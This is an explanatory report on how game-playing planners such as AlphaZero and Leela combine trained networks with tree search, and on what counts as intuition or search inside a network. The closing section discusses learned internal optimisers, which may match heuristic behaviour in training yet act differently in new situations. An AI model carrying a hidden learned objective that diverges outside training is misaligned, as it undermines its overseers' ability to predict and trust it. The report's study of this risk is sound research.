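# Learned Intuition and Search in Neural Planners: How to Tell Them Apart and Test Their Reliability

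## How a learned planner combines trained judgement with search

A neural planner is a program that uses a trained neural network to choose its actions. The best-known ones play board games such as chess and Go. In most of them, the network quickly evaluates a position, while a separate search procedure tries out sequences of future moves and applies the network to the positions they lead to. Other planners have no search and play the move the network ranks highest. Writers on the subject often call the network's contribution intuition and the search's contribution calculation. This description is accurate if the network matches the position to patterns from its training, but the network may instead work through the consequences of moves itself. The difference matters most in unfamiliar positions, where an old pattern can be misleading.

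Chess programs used search long before they used machine learning. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a function that its programmers had built by hand from more than 8,000 factors, according to *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* (Nielsen, 2016). One factor lowered the value of a rook stuck behind a pawn of its own colour, but by less if the pawn could move aside by capturing. The same approach failed for Go because nobody managed to turn what strong players call "good shape" into a formula. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, instead used networks trained on human games and on games against itself. Its successor AlphaZero dropped the human games and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero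 for chess, and several research groups have studied the internal workings of its network.

### The network and its fixed depth

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called parameters. Its input is a list of numbers, which for chess encode what is on each square. The network processes these numbers in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by parameters, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The intermediate numbers this produces are called activations. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training makes many small changes to the parameters, which gradually move the output closer to a target.

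*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version of Leela's network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate row of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each row is 768 numbers long, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets one square's row take in information from the others. The original network reads the last few board positions as well as the current one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses a copy that Jenner and colleagues had adjusted to read only the current board, with no loss of performance.

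A network has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass takes as many sequential steps for a routine recapture as for a ten-move combination. If the network does work out consequences within one pass, it must do so in those few steps, although each step can perform many computations in parallel. Search outside the network has no such limit, because the program can run ten forward passes or a million before it moves.

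A learned planner uses a policy network, which gives each available move a probability, and a value network, which estimates how well the position will turn out as a single number. In AlphaZero, that number ranges from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. AlphaZero and Leela use one network with two outputs, so "policy network" and "value network" often refer to parts of the same network. AlphaZero's policy output for chess has 4,672 slots, which cover every way a piece could leave every square. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

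### Growing a tree

A game tree starts from the current position, the root, and has a branch for each legal move. Each branch leads to a new position with branches of its own. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, conservatively put the average number of legal moves in a chess position at 20. At that rate there are 8,000 sequences of three moves, counting each player's turn as one move, and 64 million sequences of six. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. No program can visit them all, so a learned planner uses a policy network to choose which branches to follow and a value network to score the position where it stops.

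The usual search procedure is Monte Carlo tree search, named for older versions that scored a position by playing random games from it to the end. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped the random games and used only the network to score positions in AlphaGo Zero, the immediate forerunner of AlphaZero. One round of their search, called a simulation, goes as follows.

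1. Select: starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score, then the highest-scoring branch from there, and so on until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Evaluate: it runs one forward pass on that position, which yields a value and a probability for each legal move. It stores the probabilities on the new branches. If the game is already over, the actual result takes the place of the value.
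3. Back up: it carries the value back along the path to the root and updates the average value of each branch on the way. The sign flips at every step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.
4. Count: it adds one to the visit count of every branch on the path.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

The score in the selection step is

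Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is a position and a is a move available in it. Q(s,a) is the average value returned by simulations that went through that move, from the point of view of the player who makes it. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

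The first term rewards moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, and visits to the other moves slowly raise it through √N(s), so the search eventually returns to a neglected move. Over a long search the bonuses fade, and the choice comes to depend on the average values.

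The program can build the tree only because its designers gave it the exact rules of the game, which it uses to compute the position after each move. The network has no such simulator during a forward pass.

### Eight simulations by hand

Suppose the root has two moves. The policy network gives move A a prior of 0.8 and move B a prior of 0.2. Every visit to A returns a value of −0.2, and every visit to B returns +0.5. Let c = 1, let unvisited moves start at Q = 0, and count the root as one visit, so N(s) = 1 before the first simulation.

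| Simulation | N(s) | Score of A | Score of B | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.28 | A |
| 3 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.35 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.70 | B |
| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | B |
| 6 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.62 | B |
| 7 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.61 | B |
| 8 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.59 | B |

In the second simulation, A scores −0.2 + 0.8 × √2 / 2, or about 0.37, so its large prior earns it another visit despite its poor value. By the third simulation, A's bonus has shrunk enough that B gets its first visit, and B's value of +0.5 then keeps its score higher than A's through the eighth simulation. After eight simulations A has 2 visits and B has 6, so the program plays B, although the policy network alone would have played A. The ninth simulation would return to A, by 0.60 to 0.59, because A's bonus has grown with each visit to B.

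If the policy network had given A a prior of 0.98 and B only 0.02, the search would not have tried B until the thirteenth simulation. A search of eight simulations would therefore have played A, even though B was better. Search can correct the network's judgement, but the network's priors also determine which moves are tried first. For this reason, AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors at the root during training, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might also try moves the network rated poorly.

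In a real search, a move's average value changes because each new visit usually reaches a different position deeper in the tree. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a move that wins a pawn. The policy network favours it, but after a few simulations the search reaches a dangerous reply, the move's average value drops, and the visits shift to a safer alternative. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) shows snapshots of AlphaZero's search tree after between a hundred and a million simulations, from a game against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016. The search considers pushing a pawn to c6, but the program eventually pushes one to d5 instead.

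Stockfish instead used alpha-beta search, which assumes best play by both sides and passes the value of the resulting line up to the root. It examined 60 million positions a second, about a thousand times as many as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost 6. AlphaZero's averaging may be part of the reason. A neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and a search for the best line can carry the largest error up to the root, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions. Silver and colleagues tentatively offer this explanation in the 2017 AlphaZero paper.

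### Training the network on the search

A search on its own leaves behind nothing that applies to other positions, while a network generalises from one position to another, a contrast that *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) draws. AlphaZero's training turns the results of search into lessons for the network. The program plays games against itself and runs a search before every move. For each position it then has two training targets: π, the share of root visits that each move received, and z, the final result of the game for the player to move. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

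(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where v is the network's value for the position, p(a) is its probability for move a, and the sum runs over all moves. (A further small term discourages large parameters.) The first part pulls the value towards the result of the game. A single result is a noisy guide, because a player can lose from a good position, but over millions of games the noise averages out. The second part pulls the policy towards the visit shares.

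In the example above, the visit shares are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. With the original priors of 0.8 and 0.2, the policy part of the loss is about 1.26, using natural logarithms. It reaches its minimum, about 0.56, when the network's priors match the visit shares. A network trained to that minimum would favour B before running any simulations. The next search from a similar position would then start from better priors and could use its visits further down the tree, which in turn gives better training targets. For chess, AlphaZero repeated this cycle for 44 million games, with 800 simulations per move.

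Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, described the same kind of loop under the name expert iteration. The search is the expert and the network is an apprentice that learns to copy it, and the improved apprentice then guides a stronger expert. For Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, they trained one network to predict only the move the search chose and another to predict the share of its visits that the search gave each move. Both failed to predict the chosen move in about 47% of positions, yet the network trained on visits was some 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Visit counts show how close the alternatives were, so a network trained on them is penalised much less for confusing two good moves than for confusing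 a good move with a bad one.

With more data, the network trained on visit counts won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned to imitate, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. The network therefore played about as well with a single forward pass per move as the search did with 10,000 simulations. That search scored positions by random play, so it was much weaker than the search that trained AlphaZero.

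Leela's training follows AlphaZero's scheme, which Monroe and colleagues describe as distilling the play of the search-assisted program back into the network. For their own network, whose design Leela now uses, they skipped self-play and trained on stored games from an earlier run. The engine had searched 600 positions per move in those games. Leela's network also plays well without search, though the full engine is stronger.

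### What the network may have learned

The loss compares the network's probabilities with the visit shares, regardless of how the network computed those probabilities. For example, the search might give most of its visits to a knight sacrifice because it forces checkmate on the player's next turn. Training will then push the network to give the sacrifice a high probability, which the network could learn to do in more than one way.

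The network could have learned patterns, such as a cornered king, an open file and a knight within reach. These may have accompanied successful sacrifices so often in training that their presence alone raises the probability. In a simpler example from Jenner and colleagues, a network could learn to play knight forks, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, purely from how they look on the board.

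The network could instead have learned a search of its own, in which some layers represent the sacrifice, the forced reply and the mating move, and later layers use the outcome to raise the probability of the sacrifice. Each of AlphaZero's 800 simulations normally takes a full forward pass, but this internal search would have to fit within a single pass. It would therefore have to consider far fewer lines than the search that produced the target, or evaluate them with much less computation.

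A network could also mix the two. It might rely on patterns in quiet positions and add some calculation in sharp ones, or use both to produce the same probability. Jenner and colleagues found signs that Leela's network represents future moves in difficult tactical positions, but they do not claim that it does so everywhere. On the positions they were trained on, networks of all these kinds could give the knight sacrifice the same probability and reach the same loss, so a low loss is not enough to tell them apart.

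## Deciding what to count as intuition

The simplest argument that a policy or value network has intuition runs as follows.

1. Expert intuition is the recognition of learned patterns, which produces a judgement without step-by-step deliberation.
2. Policy and value networks recognise learned patterns and produce judgements without step-by-step deliberation.
3. These networks therefore have intuition in a functional sense: they do the job that intuition does in an expert.

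The conclusion is modest, because a network could have intuition in this sense without experiencing anything, and its intuitions could be wrong. Both premises can still be disputed.

### Intuition as recognition

The idea that intuition is recognition comes from Herbert Simon, a psychologist who also helped to found AI research. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon wrote that people speak of intuition when an expert answers quickly and cannot describe how. He argued that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that this information contains the answer. He concluded, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." People recognise a friend in the same way, without being able to list the features they used. Simon thought a computer could do this too, with rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action".

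Much of the evidence comes from chess. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With middle-game positions from real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master had evidently learned to see familiar groups of four or five pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, rather than having a better memory in general. He could hold a few chunks in mind, while the beginner had to remember single pieces.

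The sample was only three players, and later work corrected one detail. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that a 1996 analysis of many such experiments found that experts keep a slight advantage even on random positions. This is apparently because a few familiar groups turn up there by chance, which fits the theory rather well.

But remembering a position is different from choosing a move in it. Simon proposed that each familiar pattern also brings a promising move to mind. Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, cite an experiment in which a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved less than 5%. The result supports Simon's account but doesn't prove it, because ten seconds is long enough for some calculation.

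### Know-how and feeling

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, and his brother Stuart agreed with Simon that experts seldom deliberate, but disagreed about what replaces deliberation. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) describes how a beginner at chess applies rules about features such as material and control of the centre. With experience the player starts to notice larger aspects, such as a weak king's side, and eventually "the right move just pops into his head". The brothers saw no reason to think that the beginner's rules, or any others, still affect the player's choice at that stage. In their view, practice in real situations has changed the expert's brain, much as it changes a carpenter's, and no conceptual description captures the change. They also thought that Simon's store of remembered cases left too much unexplained,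 because nobody could say how an expert measures the similarity of two cases or what happens when similar cases suggest different moves.

If intuition is a bodily skill of this kind, a network without a body does not have it. But the Dreyfus brothers made an exception for games like chess. They saw "no obvious theoretical reason" why neural networks should fail there, because biological needs and social behaviour hardly matter in chess. Their objection to rules does not apply to a trained network either, since nobody gives it rules for judging positions. Taylor (2016), in *The Concept of ‘Cat Face’*, points out that Dreyfus aimed his critique at programs that manipulate symbols, and that with machine learning the programmer does not have to spell out every rule and concept. Hubert Dreyfus was still sceptical in 1992, when he wrote that neural networks were probably just getting their "deserved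 chance to fail" (quoted by Gobet and Chassy).

Psychologists have also accused the brothers of underrating calculation. Gobet and Chassy point to experiments in which chess players chose clearly worse moves when a second task occupied their working memory, which would be surprising if they found good moves by intuition alone. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) answered this kind of criticism with a passage from the brothers' 1986 book, in which a master "puts calculation in the service of intuition" by following sequences of moves to new positions and judging those intuitively. Gobet (2018) replied with another passage from the same book, which says that conscious calculation makes an expert regress towards the level of a novice. The book seems to support both readings. The passage about the master also describes fairly well how AlphaZero combines search with its value network.

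Another objection is that an intuition is a feeling. A person senses that a move is right, while a program that outputs the same move may sense nothing. Gobet and Chassy tentatively suggest that players come to associate familiar patterns with emotional responses, which then draw their attention to dangers on the board. If the feeling matters only because it guides attention, a network could do the same job, for instance with a low value that turns the search away from a move. But if intuition requires the experience itself, studying the network's moves and activations will not settle whether it has intuition, and the three-step argument makes no claim about that question.

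The remaining disagreement is about the word "intuition", which can refer to an experience (the felt sense) or a way of reaching judgements (the functional sense). Someone who wants to know when to trust a network needs the functional sense, because even in people, feeling sure of a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

### Whether a fast answer comes from recognition

A forward pass takes the same short time whatever the network does, so speed is no evidence that the network is recognising patterns. The same doubt arises about people. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe a view from early AI research that experts answer instantly by doing unconsciously the same kind of problem solving that beginners do consciously. They found this very implausible, partly because experts answer so easily, but they admitted that nobody had disproved it.

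Chess programs give some support to the doubt. Gobet and Chassy describe a program called CHUMP that played by recognition alone. It learned patterns of pieces and the moves that went with them from master games. In a new position, each pattern it recognized counted as a vote for the moves linked to it. Gobet and Chassy attribute its poor play to its inability to look ahead. Leela's network plays well without any external search, perhaps because its patterns are far richer than CHUMP's or because it does some looking ahead internally.

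A quick answer can also draw on calculation done earlier. In the transcript *Michael Redmond on Intuition*, Redmond, an American Go professional of the highest rank who commented on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, calls intuition "a half-memory". A player has a feeling about a position but no longer remembers the pattern recognition and "reading" (working out moves ahead) that went into it. AlphaZero's network likewise learns from the results of searches the program has already run. Researchers call this amortised optimisation, which means learning a mapping from problems to solutions in advance instead of solving each problem when it arises.

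A judgement can count as intuition even if it came from past calculation. A player who remembers that a certain sacrifice works is recognising something, even if it once took an hour to work out, but a player who unconsciously runs through the line again is calculating. Likewise, whether a network is using intuition depends on what it computes during the forward pass.

### What people said about AlphaGo

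DeepMind described AlphaGo in terms of intuition from the start. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016) two weeks before the match, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Go depends mainly on intuition. He said that great Go players often explain a move by saying it felt right, whereas great chess players never do and can always give their calculations. This overstates the contrast, because chess masters also claim to "see" the right move, and Chase and Simon took that claim quite literally.

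Hassabis attributed AlphaGo's intuition to its two networks and its planning to its search. His main evidence was that hand-written rules had failed in Go. A chess programmer can start by counting pieces, but this doesn't work in Go because every stone is worth the same. DeepMind therefore had AlphaGo's policy network play 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who had won. This is good reason to think the network learned a kind of judgement that experts cannot put into words, but it doesn't show how the network arrives at that judgement.

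DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo was more guarded. It noted that AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, because it selected them more intelligently and judged them more precisely, and called this "perhaps closer to how humans play". The philosopher Woosuk Park quotes the passage and points out that DeepMind gives no argument for treating the more intelligent method as the more human one. In *How to Make AlphaGo's Children Explainable*, Park (2022) compares the policy network to abduction, in which a thinker comes up with a hypothesis worth considering, and the value network to inference to the best explanation, in which the thinker settles on one. He thinks abduction has elements of both intuition and inference, so the policy network would not be purely intuitive. But Park presents the comparison as an assumption. It is based on the two networks having separate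 roles, and AlphaGo Zero later merged them into one. Park also does not examine what happens inside the networks.

Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. In *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI*, an interview for the AlphaZero book *Game Changer*, Hassabis recalls that Lee did not think AI could match human intuition yet. AlphaGo won 4–1. The result showed that the whole program, including its search, was stronger than Lee, so we can infer little from it about the networks alone.

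Lee's one win came from move 78 of the fourth game, which Taylor calls a moment of "apparently inexplicable intuition". Lee said afterwards that it was the only move he had been able to see. But he had thought for six minutes before playing it, and for another sixteen a few moves earlier, so even the most famous human intuition of the match may have relied a good deal on calculation.

### Four test cases

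The argument needs a definition of intuition that can exclude some systems. In this report, a system has a functional intuition about a situation if it responds to features it learned from earlier cases, can do so in new situations, and does not work out consequences at the time. The table applies this definition to four systems that each immediately name a good chess move or the winning side.

| System | Learned from earlier cases | Responds to new positions | Avoids working out consequences | Functional intuition |
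|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of positions and best moves | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hand-written rule that counts material | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy network that matches patterns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network that looks ahead within one pass | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A lookup table fits Simon's description of an expert's knowledge as a sort of "indexed encyclopedia", but it responds only to exact matches. In a further test, Chase and Simon's chess master saw nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, four of which he already knew. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four and 79% in the others, so knowing the whole position made almost no difference. He was recognising parts that recur in many positions, which a table of whole positions doesn't list.

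The counting rule gives each piece a fixed number of points, for example nine for a queen and one for a pawn, and favours the side with the higher total. Hassabis called this a rough but reasonable guide in chess. The rule fails the definition only because a person wrote it, which can look arbitrary. A network might learn from thousands of games to do nothing but count pieces, and its judgement would then count as intuition under the definition, while an identical handwritten rule would not. Simon, who was happy to let programmers write the conditions and actions, would probably have treated the two alike. Requiring that a judgement be learned is still useful because its history of practice helps an investigator predict where it will fail.

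The policy network counts as intuitive only if it matches patterns, which is the point in dispute. A network that looks ahead would be hard to distinguish from one that matches patterns by how it behaves. A human player whose brain looked ahead in this way might report only that the move felt right. By the functional definition, the network's judgement is not intuitive to the extent that it depends on future moves represented inside the network. How intuitive its judgement is can therefore vary from one position to the next. Looking ahead also has to stop somewhere, and the network may judge the position where it stops by recognition. How much looking ahead amounts to a search is a separate question of definition.

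### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions served them well, but they mostly agreed about when to trust it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they adopt Simon's definition and add two conditions for an intuition to be skilled. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions. A trader's sense that a share will rise fails the first, because the price already reflects any public information that could predict it. An environment can involve chance and still be regular enough, as in poker, where skilled players make better bets even though they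 lose some of them.

The trader still has hunches. Kahneman and Klein explain that when people lack skill, an answer often comes to mind because they have unknowingly swapped a hard question for an easier one. Counting pieces to decide who is winning is one such swap. In their best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at top American universities get this wrong, as do about 90% at some less selective ones.

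Kahneman and Klein conclude from the research that people can't tell correct intuitions from faulty ones by how they feel, and that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality. They recommend judging an intuition by the environment in which it is formed and by the person's history of learning in that environment.

A network's intuition can also be confident and worthless. Dreyfus and Dreyfus retell what they call a legend about a network that the army trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well on photographs from the original sets but failed completely on new ones. Someone then noticed that the pictures with tanks were from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognise shadows. Whether or not the story is true, it describes a system that meets the functional definition of intuition but cannot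 reliably find tanks. They add that two networks can agree on every training case and still respond quite differently to new ones.

A value network's output is better than human confidence in one respect, because training ties it to results. If the network has learned well, positions it values at 0.6 should produce an average result of about 0.6 when they resemble the positions it trained on, but this isn't guaranteed for other positions. AlphaGo had what DeepMind called "delusions", in which it rated lost positions as good during some long and complicated fights. In the *Game Changer* interview, Hassabis says that this happened in about one in five games in DeepMind's tests, and that the team had not managed to fix it before the match.

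### What self-play practises

Self-play in chess or Go meets Kahneman and Klein's requirement of a regular environment about as well as any setting could. The rules never change, and every game ends in a clear result. The result comes late and does not show which move decided the game, but AlphaZero's search also supplies a training target for each move. Practice is abundant but its coverage is limited, because a program that plays itself meets mainly the positions that its own choices lead to. The positions it meets, and how often it meets them, make up its training distribution.

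A gap can persist under AlphaZero's search formula. Suppose the policy network gives one move a prior of 1 in 10,000, while its top-ranked move keeps an average value of 0.1. With c = 1, and with unvisited moves starting at Q = 0, the low-prior move's score after 800 simulations is 0.0001 × √800, or about 0.003. That is far below 0.1, so the search has still not tried the move. Because the move has no visits, training lowers its probability further. The search would need about a million simulations to try it once. The noise AlphaGo Zero added at the root occasionally gives such moves a chance, but only in positions the program reaches.

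Feedback from self-play can also mislead. Both sides use the same network, so they can both miss the refutation of a bad plan. The plan then keeps winning, and the value network learns to rate it highly. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments that teach the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his hunches come true.

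DeepMind had a similar worry before the Lee match. The team measured AlphaGo's progress against its own earlier versions, and Hassabis recalls fearing that it had learned to beat itself in ways that would not work against other opponents. Lee's move 78 illustrated the problem. According to Taylor, the policy network had assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an opponent playing it, and the move had not appeared in the amateur games AlphaGo learned from or in its games against itself.

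Human masters have gaps as well. Textbooks treat the ending of king and queen against king and rook as elementary, but in a study that Gobet and Chassy cite, world-class grandmasters took on average four times as long to win it as perfect play would, and would often have managed only a draw. This suggests that chess masters do sometimes face new challenges, although Kahneman and Klein name chess as one of the few activities in which a master never does.

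After the match, DeepMind built an "anti-AlphaGo" that picked moves AlphaGo had not explored, to fill such gaps. The source is *Exploring the Frontiers of Knowledge*, notes on a 2017 talk by Hassabis that a Go player posted online as Uberdude. By the time of the talk, AlphaGo no longer made its mistake against Lee's move, though Uberdude did not know whether the anti-AlphaGo was the reason.

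## Deciding what to count as search

AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search counts as search by any definition. It is less clear what a network would have to do within one forward pass to qualify. Several definitions are in use, and the same network can meet one but not another, because some concern a system's internal computation and others its behavior.

### Optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as moves or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The complete AlphaZero program fits this definition because it examines many moves and computes a value for each. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it keeps water in the bottle very well, because its designer did the searching.

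Training a network is also a search through possible parameter settings, but the resulting network need not search. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that does search a mesa-optimiser. A table that learns the correct output for each input separately cannot be one, and they think image classifiers generally aren't either.

This definition depends on internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained that the definition was chosen because a network that searches could behave the same as one full of heuristics (rules that go straight from features of the present situation to a judgement) throughout training, but very differently in new situations.

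The definition leaves out many systems that look goal-directed. Abram Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that it excludes thermostats, plants and probably guided missiles. A missile may track its target and calculate a course from a formula without comparing two courses. Demski calls this control, and uses selection for trying out options and keeping the best. *asot consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* extends the point to AlphaGo's policy network, which steers games towards a win against resistance whether or not it searches. If steering of this kind were the standard, a lookup table filled with perfect moves would count too. That broader standard may be useful for judging how dangerous a system is, but it doesn't help us find out how a network chooses its moves, because any strong network meets it.

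Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of when training would produce an optimiser. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a different response. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching for itself in every situation, and spread the rest over the N situations as ready-made responses. Each situation then gets

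(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Say that each bit of searching ability costs training 10 bits. With 5 kinds of situation, each of them loses 2 bits of ready-made response for every bit of search it gains, so search does not pay. With 100 kinds, the loss is only 0.1 bits and search pays easily.

Chess has a huge variety of positions, which seems to favour search. But many of those positions share regularities such as forks and pins, so one ready-made response can work in many of them, and the effective N may be much smaller than the number of positions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that training may favour thermostat-like control, except in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes. It's hard to say in advance which consideration matters more in chess.

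### Direct and amortised optimisation

The AI researcher Beren Millidge draws the line according to when a system does the work of solving a problem. A direct optimiser works on the problem in front of it, while an amortised one relies on what it learned from other problems in training. Millidge's formulas come from statistics, where the task is to infer an unknown quantity θ from data x. With the notation slightly tidied, direct optimisation is

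q∗ = argmin over q of KL[ q(θ) ‖ p(x, θ) ]

Here "argmin" means the q that makes the expression after it as small as possible, where q assigns a probability to each possible θ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly q matches p(x, θ), the probability of x and θ occurring together under a model of the problem. Suppose θ can only be A or B, with p(x, A) = 0.1 and p(x, B) = 0.3. The divergence is smallest when q keeps the same ratio, so q∗ is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. New data would require a new minimisation.

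Amortised optimisation is

φ∗ = argmin over φ of E[ L(θ∗, f(x; φ)) ]

Here f is a network with parameters φ, L is a loss that measures how far the network's answer is from the known solution θ∗, and E is the average over a collection of solved problems. The minimisation is over φ and takes place during training. When a new problem arrives, the network computes f(x; φ∗) without further minimisation.

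In chess, x is a position and the answer is a move. Monte Carlo tree search is direct because it builds a new tree for each position. AlphaZero's policy training is amortised. Its searches supply the solutions, and L is the policy part of its loss, −Σ π(a) · log p(a). With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best move, while an amortised one would only fit its collection of solutions perfectly, including any mistakes in it.

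Every trained policy network is amortised in this sense, because the label describes where its answers came from, not what it does with a position during a forward pass. Millidge recognises that for some problems a network might predict solutions best by solving the problem directly somewhere inside itself. He tentatively thinks that a fixed number of layers makes powerful searches of this kind difficult. One reader replied that nobody really knows what structure a direct optimiser needs.

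### Planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, needed a definition that they could check inside a particular network. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, and it is "model-free", which means that its designers gave it no separate model for predicting what its actions would do. Researchers who train such systems usually define planning as the use of a model of this kind, which would rule the network out from the start. Bush and colleagues instead set three conditions for an agent to count as planning:

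1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates the plans by predicting their consequences, by whatever method.
3. The plans influence what it does.

This definition is close to the view in classical AI, where planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. It covers planning at the moment of decision, but not the use of a model during training to improve a policy. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, Bush and colleagues don't require an explicitly represented objective, and they don't clearly require the agent to compare plans. An agent seems to meet all three conditions if it forms one plan, notices that a wall blocks it and repairs the plan, even if it never had two plans to choose between. The third condition excludes a network that represents its future moves but chooses its actions on other grounds. Bush and colleagues conclude from evidence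 inside the Sokoban network that it plans.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues, who designed this type of network, had earlier defined planning by its effects. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), they expected a planner to generalise to many different situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when given more time to think. They asked whether a definition should deny that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planning process almost perfectly.

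I would want to know where the imitation holds.

 

The answer depends on the range of puzzles. If the imitation stays accurate on much larger and stranger puzzles than those in training, a network of limited size would be very unlikely to achieve this without doing something like the original steps. If it fails on those puzzles, a definition based on mechanism captures a real difference. The three effects are therefore better evidence of planning than a definition of it. Very good heuristics might produce the first two without planning, and a program that always stops its search after 800 simulations gains nothing from extra time even though it searches.

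"Thinking" can also refer to something a system does before it answers, as when a language model writes out intermediate steps. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats this kind of thinking as an action that the policy selects, and does not require it to involve prediction or search. Thinking in this sense differs from the computation within a forward pass.

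### Whether there is a line to draw

*Searching for Searching for Search* objects that search and heuristics have no clear boundary between them. Because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps, a network can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics. Conversely, one can describe even a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". The essay tries a definition broad enough to cover every kind of search, then rejects it as useless because it gives no guidance to someone looking inside a network.

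A network's fixed depth doesn't rule out search. AlphaZero searches, even though it also stops after a set number of simulations. A small search can fit into a few layers. For example, a search over two moves at each of three turns has eight lines to evaluate, and a network can evaluate them in parallel.

The thermostat is a weaker example of search than it looks, because it compares the temperature with a setting and applies a rule, without predicting what "up" or "down" would do to the room. If someone rewired the heating so that "up" cooled the room, a controller that searched would switch to "down" once its predictions took account of the change. The thermostat has no predictions to correct, so someone would have to rewrite its rule. We can therefore test whether a system searches by changing its predictions, which should change its choices.

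There are still intermediate cases. Demski notes that as evaluating each option takes more resources, a system can try fewer of them, until it has to commit to one without testing it. *Searching for Searching for Search* suggests looking for the components of search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing and eliminating options, which are easier to define than search as a whole.

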